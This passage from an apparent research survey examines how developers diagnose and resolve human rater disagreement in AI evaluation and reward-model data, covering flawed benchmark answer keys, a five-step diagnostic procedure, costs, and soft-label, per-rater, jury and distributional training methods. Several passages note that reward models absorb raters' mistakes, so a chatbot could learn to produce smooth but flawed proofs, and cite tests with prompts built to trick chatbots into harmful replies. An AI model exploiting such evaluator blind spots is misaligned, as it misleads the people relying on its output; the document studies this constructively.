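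Chew and colleagues found that whether raters make more errors on ambiguous items depends on which of two definitions of error is used. In the VariErr data, raters' labels departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, partly because more labels must differ from the consensus when raters are more divided. When an error meant a label that the rater later rejected, greater ambiguity went with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.68, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). Raters more often withdrew labels that had few votes, so an unusual label may be a better warning of error than disagreement over the item.

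Raters' confidence can also help identify which judgements are more likely to be right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

### When the answer key is wrong

All three designs need reference answers, which usually come from experts. Recent audits of difficult benchmarks have found that these answers are often wrong.

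*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields and describes each answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could answer. Reviewers with graduate training gave feedback before organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

Rejecting questions when a model's answer matches the answer key can raise the share of wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer won't match a wrong key. Suppose 5% of submitted keys are wrong, and models match 80% of the correct keys and none of the wrong ones. Of 100 questions, the filter keeps 19 with correct keys and all 5 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

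The research organisation FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's organisers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at about 18%, so the auditors disagreed as well.

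In *HLE-Verified*, a broader audit, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) combined specialist reviews with repeated attempts by AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One original answer was that a method for speeding up language models would reject some proposed words even when the two models involved were identical. The correct acceptance rate is exactly 1, and the question's author had confused small hardware differences with the theory.

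Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, not the answer. The scores of seven models before and after the revision give a better estimate of how many questions had faulty wording or a wrong answer. Scores rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on the text-only exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. AI models also helped find and repair the errors, so some of the improvement may reflect answers that models tend to give.

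FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

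A faulty key distorts a test of raters in a predictable way. On yes-or-no questions, if the key is wrong on a share *e* of items and a rater is right with probability *p* on every item, then

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If 20% of the answer key is wrong, an expert who is right 95% of the time scores 77%, and a novice who is right 70% of the time scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. If the wrong answers reflect a common misconception that the novice shares, the novice can even outscore the expert. When capable raters repeatedly reject the same reference answer, the developer should check that answer before concluding that the raters are wrong.

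### Carrying results over to harder items

The main limit of these tests is that the items with known answers may be easier than the ones that matter. Suppose raters catch 95% of planted errors in proofs that take a specialist ten minutes to check, 85% in those that take an hour and 65% in those that take a day. Their average of 82% is a poor guide to how many errors they would catch in proofs that take a month. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the errors a model makes after training on human approval.

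A correction made on one question may not apply to another, even a closely related one. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked one group about a different aspect of the same topic. People answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Jain and colleagues found that the kind of help that worked best across all their sentences was not the best for those where the AI's confidence was low.

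Matching items by what they demand may work better than relying on an average score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored more than 16,000 language-model test items on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each item requires. These scores predicted a model's success on new items better than other methods did, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. The study tested models, not human raters, but a developer could score the planted-error items and the disputed ones the same way. If the disputed proof needs more specialist knowledge than any test item, the test results don't show whether the raters can judge it.

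Harder items can also come from finished research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that researchers solved after an AI model's training data ended, since the answers are known but the model hasn't seen them. Human raters would also have to not know the answers. Such problems can be much closer to real research than exam questions are, though they exclude problems that nobody has solved.

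As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure whether performance carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. But the developer can at least test the extrapolation on items that specialists can check, by using the raters' results on easier items to predict their accuracy on the hardest ones. If the prediction is 80% and the raters manage 55%, the developer has no good reason to trust a similar prediction for the disputed proof.

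## Deciding what to do with a disputed item

Each test so far rules out only some causes of a split vote, so a developer with hundreds of disputed items has to combine the tests. It makes sense to start with those that take the least effort, so that specialists review only the items that need their expertise.

A simpler approach would be to decide by type of task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on the rater's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They would resolve disagreement at the observable end and keep it at the other. That is a reasonable first guess, and they accept that raters also make mistakes on subjective tasks. But the validity of a proof doesn't fit naturally on this scale, because it has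 one right answer that most people can't observe. A rater may also fail to flag a sexist remark only because they don't know the slur in it. So the developer still has to find the cause of each disagreement item by item.

### The combined procedure

1. Repeat the item with the same raters after a delay, mixed in with other work.
2. Clarify the question or add missing context, then collect new ratings.
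3. Look for camps in the ratings already collected, and for what predicts which camp a rater is in.
4. Ask for reasons, along with a few factual questions about the item.
5. Give the item to better-equipped raters, and check their answer independently.

A split can have several causes, so the developer recounts the vote after each step and stops when the cause is clear. The table shows what to expect from each cause.

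| Test | Slip | Unclear question | Inability to judge | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The odd vote disappears | Stable if raters keep their own reading | Unstable if raters guess, stable if they follow a misleading cue | Stable, except for close calls |
| Clarify | Usually disappears, because raters answer afresh | The split shrinks | The split remains | The split remains |
| Camps | None | Possible, if raters read a word differently every time | None if raters guess, otherwise camps that follow skill or a shortcut | Often, and they follow priorities |
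| Reasons | The rater withdraws the answer | Raters have answered different questions | Vague, missing or false | Same facts, different weights |
| Better-equipped raters | Little extra skill needed | May split too | Move to an answer that independent checks support | Stay split after passing factual checks |
| **Response** | **Correct** | **Reword and rate again** | **Refer to an expert or aided rater** | **Keep several answers** |

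If an item still fits no column after all five tests, the developer should withhold it.

Repeating the question, clarifying its wording and checking whether raters fall into camps can't reliably separate inability from a difference in values. These checks are still worth doing early because they inexpensively remove the other causes of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues match causes to remedies, such as retraining raters who break the instructions and repairing items that lack information. But they have no category for a rater who follows the instructions carefully and still can't judge the item.

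Much of the clarifying can happen before the main labeling starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its instructions, and treated the remaining disagreement as real. It points out that all five raters gave different labels on only about 1% of items, but this is weak support, because even five people guessing among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. A trial also can't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from differing values or an inability to judge.

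Clarifying can go too far if the labels no longer match what people mean by the word. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to reach high agreement on violence in television programmes, but whose scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer can guard against this by asking a few people outside the project whether the new labels match their own use of the word.

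### Diagnosing the proof and the joke

Suppose the developer runs all five tests on the proof. When the raters judge it again, one of the six who accepted it turns out to have clicked the wrong button, so the vote becomes 5 to 5. The developer then explains that "correct" means every step is valid, and one rater who had rejected the proof only because of its notation now accepts it. The vote is 6 to 4 again, even though the developer has removed two causes of disagreement.

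The four raters who now reject the proof often vote together on other proofs. Their reasons all concern a possible division by zero in the seventh step, while the six who accept it say that the argument looks standard. A specialist who hasn't seen the votes finds a case where the divisor is zero and the conclusion fails. The developer marks the proof incorrect, although the majority accepted it both at the start and after four tests.

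All ten raters give the same answers about the joke when asked again, and nobody changes their mind after learning that the listener would be an adult who asked for dark humour. They don't split into the same groups on other jokes, which is only weak evidence against a difference in values. When the developer asks for reasons, two of the four who would allow the joke learn that its target has just died and change their answers, as in the earlier example, so the vote becomes 8 to 2 against allowing it.

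The remaining two know everything the others know and still think the assistant may tell the joke. No expert can correct them, because they haven't made a factual mistake that anyone can find. The developer should keep both answers, with the revised counts, and decide separately what the assistant will do.

Many projects apply one rule to every dispute. In *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems, any disagreement over whether a solution is correct goes to a senior expert, whose decision is binding. This rule suits a dispute over a proof, but in a dispute over a joke it would replace the raters' votes with one person's opinion.

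### A batch of 1,000 items

In an invented batch of 1,000 yes-or-no items with five raters each, the raters agree on 700 and split on 300. The table shows how the procedure sorts the 300 and how a majority vote would have handled them.

| Group | Items | Response | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by rewording | 60 | Use the new ratings | Wrong label on 20 |
| Settled by correcting slips | 45 | Correct the votes | Right on all 45 |
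| Settled by checked expert answers | 120 | Use the expert answer | Wrong label on 50 |
| Stable value camps | 50 | Keep both answers | The larger camp wins |
| Undetermined | 25 | Withhold | A label with no sign of doubt |

Majority vote gives the right label on the slips, because one or two careless votes can't outvote the rest of the panel. But it gives the wrong label on 70 (31%) of the 225 items that turned out to have a settled answer. If the same three raters oppose the same two on all 50 value items, the two have no influence on any of those labels.

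The developer should report how many items they withheld, because withholding disputed items raises the agreement figure even though the raters judged no better. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) drops items that are hopelessly ambiguous, partly to stop difficult cases from lowering its agreement figure. In the invented batch, all five raters agree on 70% of items. Dropping the 75 items that have no single settled answer would raise that to 76%, and dropping every split item would raise it to 100%.

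It helps to decide in advance when to withhold a disputed item. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had a senior haematologist settle disputes over questions about patients with a blood cancer, and excluded a question if the haematologist also abstained. Disputed items don't always have to be removed, though. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, had 57 items on which two stages of review conflicted. The researchers removed 21 that didn't test the intended risk and kept the other 36 with a flag.

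The 700 agreed items also need some checking. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two raters labelled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed every post. They changed 120 (23.5%) of the 511 labels the raters had agreed on. On 80 of the disputed posts, their final label matched neither rater's, so choosing between the raters' two labels would not have been enough. The reviewers could have been wrong, since one proposed each label and the other checked it, and the second may have accepted proposals too easily. They recorded no reasons for their decisions on the 489 disputed posts, so nobody can now tell how many of the disputes came from slips or unclear instructions.

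Five unanimous raters should be wrong less often than two, unless they share an error. In OMIBench, senior reviewers re-examine a random 5% of items each week. In the invented batch, 5% of the agreed items is 35. That sample would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 23.5%, but it would miss a rate of 2% about half the time.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a rating costs $1, a rating with reasons $3, and a review by two experts $100 per item. The original 5,000 ratings cost $5,000, and sending all 300 split items straight to the experts would cost another $30,000.

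Repeating the 300 items costs $1,500 and removes the 45 slips. Rewording the other 255 costs $1,275 and settles 60. Looking for camps among the raters takes an analyst a day, say $500, and asking for reasons on the remaining 195 items costs $2,925. If the reasons and factual questions identify the 50 value items, the developer can send the experts the 145 items still unexplained, plus ten of the 50 as a check. The expert review costs $15,500, which brings the total to $21,700.

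The repeats don't change any majority labels in this example. They pay for themselves by keeping 45 items away from the experts, which saves $4,500. If an expert review cost only $20, sending everything to the experts would be cheaper, but they would then be answering unclear questions and deciding the 50 value items by their own values.

Even the cheaper plan costs more than four times as much as the original ratings. Seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. A developer with less money can put a random 60 of the 300 items through every test. If 24 of the 60 need an expert, the share of all 300 that need one is probably between 29% and 53%. This range is wide, but it is enough to tell whether the main problem is the instructions or the raters.

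Predicting which items will cause disagreement and collecting extra ratings only for those would be cheaper still. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this for HealthBench, using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their model scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would be little help. A better way to save money is to ignore disputes that don't matter. The myeloma researchers recorded whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, and a developer could do a similar check before paying for an expert.

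Experts don't always settle an item either. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions, which were first rated by medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections of the answers, nearly all of which either the raters or GPT-5 had disputed. In about 70% of the comparisons on these sections, a rater had passed something that an expert called an error, and the reverse happened in fewer than 3%. Since the researchers chose sections that already looked suspicious, the 70% doesn't apply to ordinary answers.

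Pairs of medical experts reviewing the same section disagreed on 19% of 114 sections. Fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed on 33% of 203. So the share of undetermined items in the invented batch, 25 of the 145 that needed an expert (about 17%), is not unrealistically large. A developer who paid for only one expert per item would not have known about them.

### When a criterion mixes fact and value

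To answer "Is this medical advice too risky?", a rater has to estimate how likely harm is and decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an assistant tells someone with a new headache to take a painkiller and see a doctor if the headache lasts more than three days. Three raters think about what would happen if 10,000 people followed this advice.

| Rater | Expected cases of serious harm | Most the rater would accept | Vote | Vote if the true figure is 5 |
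|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Too risky | Too risky |
| B | 10 | 100 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | Acceptable | Too risky |

B and C cast the same vote for unrelated reasons. B agrees with A about how much danger there is but not about how much to accept. C would accept as much danger as A but disagrees with A about how much there is.

The developer can replace the original criterion with two questions:

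- Of 10,000 people who sent this message and followed the advice, how many would come to serious harm that an immediate visit to a doctor would have prevented?
- What is the highest number at which an assistant should still give the advice?

The question about harm has a right answer, at least in principle, so the developer takes it to specialists or looks for published data. If the checked figure is 5, the developer substitutes it for each rater's own estimate and recalculates the votes. This changes C's vote but not B's, and the remaining disagreement comes from different limits on acceptable risk.

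Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench's creators list differences in risk tolerance and perceived severity among the reasons its physicians disagree. But sorting criteria into fact and value is difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or normative, meaning about what ought to be done. The models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.43, and the share they called normative ranged from 71% to 91%.

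The split can fail because the question about acceptable risk also depends on facts. A sensible limit depends on what happens if the assistant gives more cautious advice. Someone who has never worked in an emergency department may set the limit at 1 without realising how many people this would send there unnecessarily, and someone who has never had a stroke or cared for a person who has may misjudge how bad it is to live with the effects. Answering the evaluative question therefore also takes expertise, and the doctor and the patient each have a different part of it.

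The developer can show raters the likely consequences of several limits, along with accounts from patients and emergency staff, and let them revise their answers. If well-informed doctors and patients still set different limits, the developer should record both limits, because knowing more about the consequences doesn't entitle doctors to decide how much risk other people should accept.

### Who decides who is competent?

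A serious objection to the whole procedure is that it lets the developer dismiss anyone who disagrees as incompetent. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), raters judged the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. They had to reach a kappa of 0.65 to take part, which all 14 did, and those whose agreement later fell too low had to stop, retrain and qualify again. If a supporter and an opponent of the uprising interpret a comment differently, this rule treats the difference as a lack of skill.

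Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that the people best placed to judge are sometimes in the minority, even on factual questions. They imagine an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows which other datasets someone could combine with it. Her colleagues miss the risk, and a majority vote discards her warning. But they don't think every minority view is worth keeping, and they warn against treating membership of a marginalised group as expertise in itself. They argue that such expertise comes from reflecting with others on the group's situation and resisting its oppression, so a developer can't secure it with demographic quotas alone.

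The best reply is to restrict how developers test competence. Both camps should help choose the test items and accept the reference answers before anyone sees the results. Everyone, including the majority and the experts, should take the same test. This would work for the proof, because both camps could agree in advance that certain planted errors are errors. If the camps can't agree on any test items, the developer has no good reason to call either camp incompetent and should treat the dispute as undetermined.

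These rules help, but the developer still chooses the criterion and whom to hire, so the objection is partly right. If the developer keeps the original votes and the reasons for overruling them, outsiders can at least challenge the decision.

### Is disagreement valuable in itself?

Someone might also object that the procedure settles too many disputes. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve legitimate variation as an end in itself. They exclude errors, but accept that there is still no reliable way to tell errors from legitimate variation. If they are right, a developer who resolves 225 of 300 disputes has probably removed some legitimate views by mistake.

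Xu and colleagues suggest a useful compromise for cases that need a single decision. When judges disagree, a court issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise set one policy for the assistant and record the views of the two raters who would allow the joke.

Fazelpour and Fleisher give a more practical reason to keep a record, which also applies to the proof. Disagreement among informed people is evidence about how confident anyone should be. After the specialist finds the flaw, the six votes for "correct" no longer count as a reasonable view of the proof, but they show how easily raters like these miss such a flaw, which is useful to know the next time they accept a proof.

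### Disagreement without fault

Two raters may disagree without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement and dispute whether it is possible. If one rater says a joke is too cruel and another says it isn't, it seems that one of them must be wrong. Each might be describing only their own standards, but then they don't contradict each other. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could add that one of them is wrong even if nobody can ever show which.

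The developer can keep both answers without settling whether objective moral truths exist. The only requirement is that no available test shows either rater to be at fault, and someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept that. An answer that is kept may still be morally wrong, so keeping it shouldn't count as endorsing it.

Faultless disagreement also occurs on questions that don't involve values. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people judged whether "Technological advances generally come in waves" implies "Advances in electronics come in waves". 82 said yes, 17 said the first statement leaves the second open, and one said the first contradicts the second. Both the 82 and the 17 have a defensible reading, since a general rule can have exceptions, but the single vote for contradiction was probably a mistake. In their study of toxic comments, Schouten and colleagues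 found similar differences in perspective on at most 19% of the comments for any one question.

Competent people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two doctors could read the same studies of headaches and estimate 3 and 8 cases of serious harm per 10,000 people, without either reasoning badly. So experts who remain divided after every factual check may still be disagreeing about facts. In that case the developer should report the range of estimates and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

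### Answers that can't be compared

Some pairs of answers may not be comparable. Suppose one reply to a grieving user is warm but vague, and another is blunt but useful. A rater who prefers neither might think they are equally good, or might think they are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either.

Philosophers test whether two options are exactly equal by slightly improving one of them. The developer fixes an awkward sentence in the blunt reply and confirms that the rater prefers the new version to the old one. The rater then compares the new version with the warm reply. If the original replies were exactly equal, the rater should now prefer the improved one. If the rater still has no preference, the originals probably weren't equal.

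Xu and colleagues accept that some options are incomparable and recommend letting raters record ties. But a single "tie" button doesn't distinguish equal replies from incomparable ones. Forcing a choice is worse, because a competent rater who finds the replies incomparable may choose differently on different days, which looks the same as guessing on the repeat test. The form should therefore offer "neither is better" as well as "I can't judge".

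A rater who can't say which of two replies is better overall may easily say which would better help the user arrange a funeral by Friday. But someone has to decide that this is the purpose that matters, and raters may disagree about that decision even when they agree on which reply serves the purpose better.

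## Training and evaluating models without averaging disagreement away

Once a developer has sorted the disputed items by cause, reducing the votes to one label per item would waste most of that work. Several training methods keep more of the information. Some models learn to predict how the votes divide or how each rater will answer, and some reward models give each response a range of scores instead of one. But these methods preserve disagreement whatever its cause, so they can preserve raters' mistakes as easily as differences in values.

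### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer. The model takes in the item and puts out a probability for each answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the shares and the probabilities:

L = −Σ q_k log p_k.

Here q_k is the share of raters who gave answer k and p_k is the model's probability for it. If 60% of raters call the joke too cruel, the loss is

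L = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.67 there and 0.98 at p = 0.9. A majority-vote label gives a loss of −log p instead, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the model learns to be certain.

Reward models learn from pairs, so suppose the ten raters compare an answer containing the cruel joke with one containing a milder joke, and six prefer the milder one. The standard loss for a pair is

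L = −s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(d)),

where s is the share who prefer answer A, d is the reward gap r_A − r_B, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). This is the soft-label loss with σ(d) in place of p. It is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With a majority label, the loss falls for as long as the gap grows, and only a penalty on large rewards or an early end to training keeps the gap small.

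### What the 0.6 means

For the joke, 0.6 is the share of raters who preferred the milder version. If the raters are a random sample of users, it also estimates the share of all users who would prefer that version. Adding raters improves this estimate, reducing its standard error from 0.15 with ten raters to 0.015 with 1,000.

Now suppose the same ten people compare a flawed proof with a correct one, and six prefer the flawed proof because it reads more smoothly. The loss is identical, so the reward model scores the flawed proof 0.405 higher. If 60% of all available raters would make this mistake, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about three percentage points, but the flawed proof would still score higher. The reward model learns the raters' mistake, and a chatbot trained on its rewards would learn to write smooth, flawed proofs.

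A soft label of 0.6 is a reasonable way to express doubt about a proof if about 60% of the proofs with that vote share are correct, but a vote share usually doesn't match that probability. Suppose half of all proofs are correct, and each rater independently gives the right verdict 60% of the time. A 6 to 4 vote for "correct" then means a 69% chance that the proof is correct, and a 60 to 40 vote means a chance above 99.9%, but the soft label is 0.6 in both cases. If the raters share an error, even the 99.9% figure is unreliable, and the developer needs a reference answer.

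### A separate output for each rater

A soft label also discards who gave which answer. To keep this information, a developer can train one network with a separate output, called a head, for each rater. The network takes the item and the rater's identity as input. Training minimises the total error over all ratings, and each rating updates only the shared part of the network and that rater's head. For a new joke, the model predicts each of the ten raters' answers instead of one share. It also predicts specialists' and novices' answers to a new proof separately, which is useful if the developer later learns who can judge proofs.

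Each head needs many ratings from its rater. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative that represents each rater by a learned vector and works with thousands of raters who each rated only a few items.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared the methods on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and gave the third a head for each of the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts.

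| | Majority labels | Soft labels | A head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Confidence when wrong on those splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The study concludes that none of these methods recovers the information that majority vote discards, and that developers have to change how they collect ratings. That may be right, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method recovers this information. The study appears to count the majority label as correct, so it would mark a model wrong for predicting the minority's answer.

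The majority label among three raters also depends partly on luck. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split 2 to 1, the majority says "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that predicted the population's views perfectly would therefore score 60% on such posts, about what the soft-label model scored. The lower confidence of the soft-label and per-rater models is better evidence that they learned something from the disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that the per-rater model also had a handicap, because they averaged its heads to get a final answer, which merges the raters again.

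Muhumuza and colleagues argue that raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive" had different thresholds and had not misread the post. Raters highlighted the words behind their choice, and in 73.1% of pairs with different labels the highlighted words overlapped substantially. This is evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't rule out an inability to judge, because a rater who misjudges how severe a slur is would highlight the same word as a rater who judges it correctly. The researchers accept that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

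### Jury learning

If a model predicts every rater's rating, a developer can choose whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system for this in *Jury Learning* (2022), using 107,620 social-media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. Their neural network takes the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender or political affiliation. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

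The developer then describes a jury, for example twelve seats of which four go to Black women. To judge a new comment, the system does the following:

1. It draws raters at random who fit the seats.
2. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve predictions.
3. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages.

The predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because that depends on whose judgement a community ought to follow. But the moderators chose whose judgement to follow openly, whereas under a majority vote it depends on who happened to rate the comments.

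Gordon and colleagues suggest that a developer could also give more weight to doctors with particular training when doctors disagree about a scan. By the same reasoning, a developer could fill the jury for a proof with specialists. But the specialists are simulated and haven't checked the proof. If the network can't detect the division by zero, it has to predict their votes from how the proof resembles others they rejected. Taking the median protects against a few bad predictions, but Gordon and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against an error that affects most jurors.

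### What a single reward averages

Most reward models have no information about who gave each rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, or a lapse of judgement. The paper proves that when hidden context varies, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of rewards.

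Suppose 60% of raters rank three jokes, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A.

| | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Joke B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Joke C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Joke B gets the highest reward even though only 40% of raters prefer it to A. Fitting the reward model to these votes gives B a reward about 0.3 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A. If nobody had compared joke C with the others, A would have come first. So averaging over raters with different preferences doesn't always favour the majority, and the outcome can depend on which other answers are in the data.

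Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If those who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater has at stake. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but four in five comparisons favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

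In the Pell Grant case, the hidden context is a difference in need. When raters differ in competence instead, the same averaging gives a specialist who found a flaw no more weight than a novice who judged by style.

### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains on the same votes but gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

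−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. To fit a 60/40 split, the fraction inside the brackets has to be about 0.25. The means could differ by 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or by 1 with a combined spread of about 4. One pair therefore can't reveal how wide the spread is, and the model has to infer it from how the answers fare in other comparisons.

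The researchers tested this on data with a known hidden context. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer for half the pairs and the more harmless one for the other half, but the model wasn't told which half a pair came from. The researchers measured how much of the variation in reward came from differences between answers, as opposed to the spread of rewards within each answer. That share was 89% with the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with the two combined. The drop revealed that the raters were answering two different questions.

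Taking the spread into account also made the model less likely to prefer harmful replies. The researchers tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, each paired with one safe and one harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for 32.1% when it compared average rewards, but for only 13.4% when it compared the reward at the bottom 1% of each reply's range. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

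But this cautious rule favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so it would usually choose something bland over the joke. It might also choose a simpler proof over a correct one that only specialists can follow. Since hidden context includes raters' mistakes, the developer can't tell from a wide spread whether the raters have different values or can't judge the answer.

### Diverging preferences in real ratings

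The disagreement in that experiment came from combining two sets of instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement among raters who had the same instructions. They counted a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. The table lists all the causes they found in the sample they sorted by hand.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
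|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of inability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
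| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Many pairs had more than one cause, so the columns add up to well over 100%. MultiPref includes prompts from a data set about harmful requests, which probably explains its many disputes over refusals. Most of the causes look like matters of taste or policy, but length is harder to interpret, because a rater who can't check an answer's content may judge it by its length.

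Standard reward models treated pairs that divided raters much like pairs they agreed on, so Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models that could flag the divided pairs. Their mean-and-spread model also uses the strength of each preference, which helps it estimate the spread. Four ties and four strong votes split evenly both suggest equal average rewards, but only the strong votes indicate a wide spread. The model treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one, and it is trained to match the raters' votes.

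The table shows how often each model picked the answer that a rater preferred. It also shows how well each model detected strongly divided pairs, where some raters much preferred one answer and others much preferred the other. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than one that raters agreed on, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
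|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Standard, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, with strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted shares of 1 to 5 scores | | | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The "earlier loss" comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. The new models are clearly better at detection, and the version that uses strength loses no accuracy. But a detection score of 0.65 is still a weak signal. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly divided. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, a developer checking 1,000 pairs could correctly flag about 57 of the 150 divided pairs while wrongly flagging about 170 others.

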